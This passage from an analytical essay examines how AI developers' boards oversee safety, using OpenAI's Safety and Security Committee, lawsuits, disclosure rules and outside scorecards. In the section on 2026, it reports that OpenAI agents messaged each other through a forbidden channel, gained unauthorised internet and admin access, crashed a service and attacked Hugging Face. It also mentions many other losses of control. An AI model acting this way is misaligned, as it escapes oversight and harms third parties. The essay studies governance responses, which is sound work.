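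The directors also had second-hand evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. He testified in 2025 that most of its material had come from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked it with the other people involved.

The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal for the new board. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. When Toner gave her account, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, answered that the review had found no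 concern about product safety or security behind the decision.

Taylor and Toner may both be right, because directors who think a chief executive is misinforming them about safety reviews can lose trust in him without believing that any particular product is dangerous. A board needs reliable information about safety to oversee it, whether or not the products are sound.

By the standard of the Delaware cases, the old board had a poor reporting system but did not ignore red flags. It asked for documents, noticed discrepancies and acted on them, though it acted badly if WilmerHale was right that it skipped a full inquiry. A judge would probably not hold directors liable for that, but someone grading the board should mark it down.

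### Two formal delays

OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024. Kolter described the committee's work when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its non-profit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript of 12 May 2026, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its members had delayed models many other times by asking questions or wanting more data before their final review. He also said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

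This testimony is better evidence than a company's description of its governance because Kolter was under oath, a lawyer for the other side could question him, and he described what the committee did rather than what powers it had. But OpenAI was a defendant in that trial and had an interest in showing that its non-profit controlled the business, and Kolter was speaking about his own committee.

In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter also did not name the delayed models or say how long the delays lasted or what problems prompted them, which is most of what someone would need to judge the delays. A formal delay could be important, such as holding back a model for six weeks because staff had not tested whether it could help with biological weapons, or much less important, such as a committee asking for three more days to read its papers.

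A lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for things that management could easily accept. For example, if OpenAI had planned to release a model in June and the committee asked for a delay that OpenAI's engineers already needed, nobody would have had a reason to object.

### Do vetoes measure oversight?

Counting delays and vetoes is tempting because they are rare, definite acts that a board cannot perform by sitting through a presentation. But the number depends on management's behaviour as well as the board's. The expected number of vetoes is roughly:

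vetoes = releases with a serious gap × the chance that the board finds the gap and acts

Suppose two companies each bring 20 releases to their boards. The first has careful management, and only one of its releases has a serious gap. Its board would stop such a release 90% of the time. The second has careless management, and ten of its releases have serious gaps. Its board would stop each one only 20% of the time.

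| | Careful management, attentive board | Careless management, inattentive board |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with a serious gap | 1 | 10 |
| Expected vetoes | 0.9 | 2 |
| Flawed releases that get through | 0.1 | 8 |

An assessor who counted vetoes would rate the inattentive board higher. To compare the boards properly, they would need to know how many flawed releases each board approved. They could estimate this by choosing some approved releases at random and having an expert search the full test records for gaps the board missed.

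An attentive board may also make its own vetoes unnecessary. If it blocks three releases in its first year because of missing tests, management will probably run those tests before seeking approval the next year. Vetoes then fall to zero because the board succeeded, as they also would if the directors had grown tired of arguing. The board's papers would help distinguish the two cases, since management's test reports should become more complete only in the first.

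Directors in ordinary companies rarely overrule management. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach studied the minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took the initiative on 8.1%. But in 63% of meetings, the directors did at least one of these things. Counting only disagreements would have missed most of the directors' activity.

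Kolter testified to two formal requests and many more delays caused by questions, which fits this pattern. The questions may well be better evidence of oversight than the formal requests, because a director who asks for missing data and gets it before the vote has no need to vote against the release.

If companies published their boards' vetoes, executives could easily stage some by setting an internal release date two weeks earlier than they intended and letting the committee postpone it. A more useful record would list, for each intervention, the problem the directors found, who already knew about it, what management changed and how the directors confirmed the change. An invented delay would be harder to hide there because the entry for what management changed would be empty.

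### What the committee is known to have been told in 2026

On 12 May, the date of the transcript containing Kolter's testimony, one of OpenAI's agents left a message for other agents through a channel it was not supposed to use. Two months later, agents using such channels attacked Hugging Face. The table below gives the main steps, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Not For Private Gain and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A "no" in the last column means only that there is no public confirmation, since the committee may have received information that OpenAI has not disclosed.

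| Date in 2026 | What happened | Is it publicly known that the SSC was informed? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first known message for other agents | No |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents but decided that the evaluation need not stop | No |
| 4 July | The agents' activity put an internal service out of action | No |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after making repairs | No |
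| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face | Yes. OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls |

The directors should not be blamed for what happened on 12 May. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed the messages between agents, and internet access that the agents should not have had, only in late May. On-call staff handled what happened on 27 June, and most companies would not tell their directors about every alert that such staff handle, since a board that heard about all of them would soon stop paying attention.

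The restart on 7 July is a better test. By then, agents had reached the internet without permission, gained administrator access to an internal service and crashed it. The company had to decide whether to resume tests in which models with reduced safeguards tried to break into software. Even without hindsight, that decision was important enough to report to the chair of a safety committee. Hawley has called the decision to continue testing reckless, according to The Next Web.

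But the people who made the decision may not have known what had happened. OpenAI wrote in August that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, although another team had seen signs of it weeks earlier. If they did not know, they could hardly have told the SSC. OpenAI also acknowledged weaknesses in how it had "responded to and escalated" the early warnings.

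In the terms of the Delaware cases, this looks more like a weak reporting system than a board ignoring red flags. Under the legal test, poor reporting inside a company can protect its board from liability, because directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reaches them. *Marchand* limits that protection by requiring directors to at least try to set up a system for the risks that matter most. OpenAI's directors, unlike Blue Bell's, could point to a dedicated committee that had reviewed and delayed releases. A critic could answer that the committee's known work concerned releases, while the danger arose in an internal evaluation.

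OpenAI's statements after the attack give some idea of the committee's role. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on stricter controls and their effects. It had linked the attack to its models only the day before, so "regularly" may describe planned briefings, or the briefings may have started earlier for another reason. Three days later, a spokesperson said the SSC was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI said it would go through the completed review with the committee.

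A committee can receive briefings without asking any questions. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in the investigation. He also asked whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations, and requested a list of them. A Delaware judge would want answers to almost exactly the same questions. Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September, but no answer appears to be public.

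OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It could also list events that staff must report to the SSC within a day, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model. With that rule in place, the committee would have learned of the problem in late May if the team that noticed it had complied. An assessor could later compare the date of each event with the date the committee heard about it.

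### Three dismissed researchers

Employees who think it is safe to do so can bring a problem to directors when managers do not. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded by posting a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026). In it, they described the dismissals and warned that the company's communications about them had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models.

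The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the three. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the July attack, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

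No independent finding supports either account. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who shares secrets, even with an evaluator it has hired, and it may be unable to discuss those reasons publicly. But whoever was right, an engineer who sees three safety researchers lose their jobs without knowing exactly which rule they broke may decide not to contact a director.

The letter makes its addressees easier to judge in one respect, because they now know of a serious allegation about the channels through which they get their information. If the SSC was among them, an attentive committee would want to see the evidence behind the dismissals, speak to the three researchers, and check whether reports from safety staff fell in the following months. It could do all this without taking the researchers' side. OpenAI could say publicly that the SSC had examined the matter, and this need not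 reveal anything confidential about the people involved.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up profits from it, and to impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for every proven violation.

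Several of the allegations bear on what directors could have known. California claims that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and that the attack resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference between those verbs is crucial for judging a board, because directors who saw a sign and ignored it would have failed the Delaware test, while directors who missed it may have been careless or badly informed. The state does not have to choose between the two at this stage, and its introduction uses "OpenAI" for both the Foundation and the company, without separating what the directors did from what the staff did.

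The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. California alleges, citing OpenAI's own claims, that the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible, so that announcement may have helped OpenAI's staff make the connection. OpenAI's reporting system either worked late or did not work at all, depending on which account is right.

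OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to investigators, according to the state's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap may be justified, because some incidents may have been trivial or have come to light only recently. An assessor of the board would want to know which figure the SSC had, and when, because directors who had seen only the public figure would have known of about a third of the incidents.

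OpenAI disputes the state's account of the company. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent", citing its technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The office alleges instead that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

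No court had ruled on the allegations that OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance when IBTimes UK reported on the case, and no later ruling appears to be public. Even a complete victory for California would not establish that the directors had overseen the company badly, because the claims concern what the two organisations did and said. The state could prove that OpenAI's public statements were misleading without proving anything about what happened in a board meeting. Naming the Foundation as a defendant also does not show that its committee did anything wrong.

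The lawsuit may still produce the best evidence yet about the committee. Because this is a civil case, the state's lawyers could demand the SSC's agendas, papers and minutes from May to July and question its members under oath about the restart on 7 July. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The public might see little of this evidence, since a judge can keep commercial secrets confidential and the parties might settle before trial, as happened in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases.

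## What developers disclose about board oversight

Outsiders have to judge OpenAI's directors largely by what the company publishes, unless a court makes the minutes of its Safety and Security Committee public. A developer can disclose three kinds of information about its board: structure (who the directors are and what powers they hold), process (how they normally work, such as how often they meet and which reports they get), and decisions (what they did on particular occasions).

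Outsiders need a record of a board's decisions to judge how well it oversees safety, because a committee can have independent members, strong powers and monthly meetings and still do nothing. A company would show that its safety committee was active if it truthfully disclosed, for example, that on 4 March the committee noticed that staff had not tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, postponed the release, and read the missing results on 15 March.

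A company that publishes examples of its committee's reviews can still pick the best ones. One committee might question management closely about 18 of the 20 releases it reviews in a year, and another about only four of 20, but they will look equally diligent if each company publishes four examples. A company could avoid this by committing in advance to describe every review of a certain kind, such as every review of a release of a model with High capability.

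### What the law requires

European rules address board oversight the most directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show compliance by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

The Code's safety and security chapter asks developers to divide responsibility for risk. Under its model arrangement, a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company handles systemic risk. The executives who run research and products manage the risks, and an executive with no responsibility for research or products supports and monitors that work. Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate. The board must also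 check whether all these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The chapter also calls for a healthy risk culture. The signs it lists include that staff can challenge decisions about risk, have incentives that do not encourage excessive risk-taking, and report in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns. The company should also act on those concerns and not retaliate against people who go to the authorities. Surveys of OpenAI's safety staff from before and after the three dismissals of October 2026 would be valuable evidence, but the Code does not require companies to publish them.

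California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices. Neither law requires a board committee, so a developer could probably comply by describing a committee of executives.

| Rules | What they require about governance | Who sees it | Largest penalty |
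|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Defined responsibilities for risk, including oversight by a board committee or similar body | The EU's AI Office sees the full framework and model reports. The public sees summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
| SB 53 | A description of the practices that ensure the company carries out its framework | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
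| RAISE Act | Much the same description | The public, with redactions | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The penalties differ greatly for a large company. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 at $35 billion. At that level, the largest European fine would be about $1.05 billion, while a $1 million state fine would equal about 15 minutes of revenue. A state could allege many violations at once, and a lawsuit does damage beyond the fine, but directors would still have more financial reason to worry about the European rules.

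SB 53 does more to inform directors through its whistleblower provisions. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. New York's law appears to have no equivalent. A director who ignored such a report would be in a much weaker position under the Delaware test, which depends on what directors knew.

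At OpenAI, the directors who must receive the reports are probably those of the commercial company. Kolter should get them too, because he has a right to that board's safety information. The public does not see the reports or what the directors do about them.

### OpenAI's report on its mission

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum could have produced the fullest public account of a developer's board. It requires OpenAI's commercial company to provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet published one, and none appears to have come out by early December. In the memorandum, the California Attorney General did not set a date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it still has time. But the most natural reading is that the report was due a year after the restructuring,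 which took place in late October 2025.

Even if the report had been on time, it might have contained little about oversight. The commercial company, which the SSC oversees, writes the report, and paragraph 17 does not mention the committee. There is also no agreed metric for a mission to benefit all of humanity, so the company can choose whatever went well. It could write about new medicines, cheaper products or the Foundation's plan to spend at least $1 billion in a year. Not For Private Gain expects philanthropy to feature prominently, and calculates that $1 billion is less than 1% of the value of the Foundation's stake. Such a report could omit whether anyone told the SSC about the agents' message board.

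The mission also omits the word "safety". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that this would make it hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. His concern applies to the report, because OpenAI could describe its mission there at length without discussing safety. But the memorandum separately requires directors to decide safety matters based only on the mission, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that safety is outside the mission.

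Delaware law contains a better model for such a report. Ebrahim (2026) writes that a public benefit corporation must report to shareholders and the public every year, and that its board decides what to report. Delaware's basic rule is weaker, requiring a statement only every two years and only to stockholders. But the board must adopt standards for measuring progress and include them in the statement, along with its objectives and facts based on those standards.

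OpenAI could do the same in public. Its board might adopt the standard that the SSC be told within a day whenever a model gains unauthorised access to the internet. If that happened 40 times in a year and the committee was told in time on 30 occasions, OpenAI would publish the result as 75% and explain the other ten cases. This would measure something the board controls, though not progress towards the whole mission.

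Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in the report. Paragraph 17 does not explicitly require any of them, and only three of the eight requests are for decisions.

| Requested topic | Kind of disclosure | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | Structure | The memorandum's wording, but not the contract that applies it |
| How and when the SSC has used its authority | Decisions | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays and other informal ones |
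| The SSC's money, staff and access to technology | Structure | A general duty to provide resources, with no figures |
| How the SSC learned of incidents, and what it did | Process and decisions | OpenAI's statement that it was briefing the committee after the July attack |
| How directors on both boards handle divided loyalties | Process and decisions | A requirement for yearly training |
| How OpenAI would carry out its "stop-and-assist" promise | Process | The promise itself, in OpenAI's Charter |
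| Whether a stock-market listing would weaken the Foundation's control | Structure | The Foundation's present powers |
| How the board decides which directors are independent | Structure and process | The memorandum's general definition |

In its stop-and-assist promise, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping a careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A board that took this promise seriously would need a way to recognise such a project, and OpenAI has published no plan for doing so. The coalition also asks about the authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), including whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

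The most revealing disclosure would probably be how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learned of incidents. OpenAI has already published a detailed chronology of the July attack, so it would only have to add when the committee heard about each step and what its members asked for. An outsider could then tell whether the committee was slow to act or management was slow to inform it.

Conflicts of interest are one reason that a board's structure alone is not enough to judge its oversight. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, draws on evidence from *Musk v. Altman* about OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. The review calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing, but a stake does not show that its owner influenced the contract. D'Angelo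 may have left the room while the others discussed it. OpenAI could answer the criticism by disclosing who took part in the decision and whether the board still regards D'Angelo as independent.

California's officials can get information without waiting for the report. Under paragraph 18 of the memorandum, members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet them twice a year, and senior people from the commercial company must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give the officials timely information about its progress. The paragraph does not mention the SSC's members, though the officials could presumably ask to meet them. According to Not For Private Gain, nothing about the meetings is public.

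### What Anthropic tells its board, its trust and the public

Anthropic promises to publish more about its models than about its directors. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from the company's models and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes these reports with some redactions, for example to protect its training methods, and aims to have credible outsiders review them. It also publishes a safety roadmap. Its goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress on them openly.

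An outsider can learn from a Risk Report why management considered a risk acceptable, but not necessarily what the directors asked about it. The report could still help someone judge the directors later. If it describes a weakness in a safeguard and somebody exploits it a year afterwards, the directors can hardly argue that nobody could have known about the problem.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust are entitled to more information than the public. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of May 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model that might be near a capability threshold could go ahead. If they decided to proceed, they first had to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust. The board also approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. In the 2026 version, Anthropic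 describes its governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP".

The 2025 policy also let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer's own conduct went to one or more directors. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends. This was useful because directors would hear about breaches without having to ask, but the officer decided which breaches were substantial and had helped make many of the decisions in question. The policy did not require the same updates for the trust, though trustees who choose directors would have good reason to want them.

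The public hears about breaches mainly when Anthropic chooses to mention them. In October 2024, for example, it disclosed that staff had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests might have slightly understated what a model could do. Anthropic considered the risk minimal. These admissions are more credible than self-praise, since a company that cared only about its image would have left them out. But outsiders cannot tell how serious these breaches were compared with any it did not disclose.

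Anyone checking compliance also has to identify which document and version applied. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so decisions made on 20 May and 30 May fall under different versions. Anthropic lists the dates, which makes the check possible. Like OpenAI, it covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a breach of the main policy is not automatically a breach of the framework that California can enforce.

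### Stock-market documents

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its business and risks in a prospectus. Anthropic's has 318 pages, nearly 100 of them on risk factors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

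The document is informative about Anthropic's structure, including the trust, the classes of shares and the board's safety and risk committee. NDTV Profit reports that it also contains a warning that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even if shareholders lose money in the near term. This disclosure makes it harder for investors to claim they were not told that a release might be late.

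Much of the rest is standard wording. Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its purpose, and that "there can be no assurance" that its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed. Lawyers include such phrases to protect the company if things go wrong. They are true, but they would be just as true of a company whose directors never looked at a test result. Readers can test any statement about oversight by asking whether a board that did nothing could honestly have signed it.

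Standard wording can also hide good conduct. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus downplays the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he is right, its directors may be more cautious than the document suggests. No regulator has vouched for the contents either, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

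After going public, companies have to disclose more about process. The SEC requires them to describe the board's role in overseeing risk before each annual shareholders' meeting, state how many times the board met, and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of meetings. In the annual report, they must explain how directors learn about cybersecurity threats. That rule covers threats to the company's own systems, so a developer could comply without discussing the risks its models pose to other people's systems.

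OpenAI appears not to have published a prospectus, though it reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. The prospectus should show whether the SSC's contractual rights will continue after the listing, since investors will want to know who can hold back the company's products.

### Should developers publish more?

Companies can reasonably object to publishing board decisions that contain details of an unreleased model, because a rival could use them. But most of what an assessor needs would be of little use to a competitor. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores in November 2026, it said it was doing so "despite its competitive sensitivity". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Pachocki wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern about helping competitors. A company that can publish the progress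 of its models should be able to publish how often its safety committee met. The comparison is imperfect because the scores made OpenAI look capable, while a list of the committee's objections might embarrass it.

Security is a stronger objection to disclosure. If a committee delayed a release because a monitor missed a certain kind of attack, attackers could learn from a full account what to try. The company could leave out the method and still publish that the committee found a gap in monitoring and delayed the release by nine days, and that an outside tester confirmed the repair. SB 53 already allows similar redactions in published frameworks, for reasons such as security and trade secrets, but the company must explain them as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

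Lawyers will worry most about legal exposure. A published record that directors knew of a problem could help stockholders sue them. Public statements can also become evidence against the company, as OpenAI's assurances about its testing have in the California Attorney General's lawsuit. These risks are a reason to advise silence, but a better reason to publish facts instead of assurances. A company takes less risk by truthfully stating that its committee met on 3 June and asked for two more tests than by claiming to have robust oversight.

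Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid many of these problems. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Companies can be franker in private, and officials can ask follow-up questions. But a regulator also depends on the company's cooperation, and California and OpenAI disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated with state investigators.

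A regulator with good access can also fail to use it. American bank supervisors examine banks' directors and managers and keep the resulting ratings secret. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and concluded that the directors and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little to make it fix the problems they did find. Because the ratings were secret, outsiders could not object that the bank's rating was too lenient.

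A developer could combine the two kinds of disclosure by giving the regulator a full record of each board safety decision immediately and publishing a shorter version a year later, when the details would be much less useful to rivals and attackers. The regulator could confirm that the published list included every decision, so the company could not publish only those that made its directors look good.

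## Outside scorecards of AI developers' governance

Several outside groups publish scorecards that grade AI developers based on their prospectuses, safety frameworks and risk reports. This lets readers compare developers without reading the documents, which few people will do. The grades mostly assess the companies and cover very little of what directors do.

### From documents to grades

To make a scorecard, a group chooses indicators, which are the questions it will ask about every company. It then decides what counts as evidence, who will judge that evidence and how much weight each indicator will have. Careful groups can choose differently at each step and give the same company quite different marks.

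Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, which are separate from the Accord of 2026. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers and whether it limits staff access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met it, and otherwise 0. The researchers did not use press reports or leaks. In the published version, OpenAI came first with 83.3%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 54%.

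The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on expert opinion. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

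The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers who read the same evidence agreed, which is the basic test of reliability. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own interests. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

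SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It assesses how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for them. Lily Stelling and colleagues used the same four headings in a 2025 study of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for one of the institute's six domains, but had its own reviewers assign the grades. Because all three judge frameworks largely by their text, a company could raise its marks by writing that its directors oversee risk, whether or not they do.

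The *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI on its duties under the law and the California memorandum. The campaign behind it had already complained to California's attorney general about OpenAI's board in May 2026. The campaign wrote in the introduction that it had never been realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. On board governance, it concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

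Anyone can check the first half of that verdict. The campaign counts Christiano as the second separate director that the memorandum required, though the word "current" leaves this open. The second half of the verdict depends on what the attorneys general intended. If they had wanted most of the Foundation's directors to stay off the commercial board, they could have demanded it. The campaign can still fairly argue that having two separate directors out of 11 leaves most of the conflict in place, but that criticizes the agreement more than OpenAI's compliance with it.

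Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the agreements and in November 2025 called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal. Both groups may be right, since Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with that proposal and the other group compared it with what it thinks a non-profit should be. Readers could not tell from a grade alone which comparison the grader had made.

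### The grades of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades in July 2026, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
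| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the value of a C+. The tables give it a C, but one sentence of the full report gives it a C+.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. The reviewers gave them credit for this and marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation. An F in this domain can therefore mean that the reviewers knew almost nothing about the company.

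### How few items concern the board

Three of the four indicators in the governance domain are about whistleblowing rather than boards. They cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether employees feel safe reporting problems. The fourth is company structure, meaning whether the company's legal set-up includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the evidence reviewers received on this indicator was a few words identifying each as a for-profit company, which is too little to judge a board by.

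The reviewers came closest to discussing boards when they graded safety frameworks. One noted that Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment decisions. The Future of Life Institute also reported that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. For OpenAI, the institute recommended removing leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, not directors.

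| Scorecard | Items in total | Items that bear on the board | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators | Company structure, and part of risk governance | Structure |
| SaferAI's criteria | Four headings | Part of risk governance, which covers who is responsible for risk and whether oversight is independent | Mostly structure |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 indicators | None | Nothing about directors |
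| *OpenAI Report Card* | Subjects drawn from the law and the memorandum | Who sits on the two boards, directors' business interests, and the safety committee's resources | Mostly structure |

These items count for little in the overall grade. If the institute's reviewers weighted the four indicators in each domain equally, company structure and risk governance would each make up 1/24 of a company's overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on structure alone would gain about 0.17 points overall, roughly half the difference between a C and a C+.

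The indicator on whistleblowing policy, which has 29 parts, also mentions directors a few times. One part is whether employees have a separate way to report senior executives, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. OpenAI and Google scored 10 out of 10 on this and Anthropic scored 0. Anthropic's score is surprising because its policy of May 2025 sent complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to one or more directors. The institute may have thought that a channel for complaints about one officer was too narrow, or it may not have found the channel in the documents it used.

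The *OpenAI Report Card* gives the most detail on individual directors. It notes that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, which OpenAI lists as a partner. It reports that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the energy company Helion. As with the Cerebras contract, these facts do not show how the other directors dealt with the conflicts.

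The campaign's criticism of OpenAI's safety work is less careful. It criticises the company for removing safety from its mission statement and for dissolving four safety teams since the restructuring, but doesn't tie either to a particular term of the memorandum. Elsewhere it says the four teams were closed over roughly two years, which would mean some closed before the memorandum existed. The complaint about the Safety and Security Committee's resources has a firmer basis in the memorandum, but it relies on doubts that Not For Private Gain had already raised.

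Graders could record how boards act if they asked for that information. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that the institute examined, an outside reviewer must assess a Risk Report on a highly capable model if the company has redacted the report significantly. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant. An indicator could count how many Risk Reports the directors had checked for significant redactions and how often they had objected.

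### Weights and missing evidence

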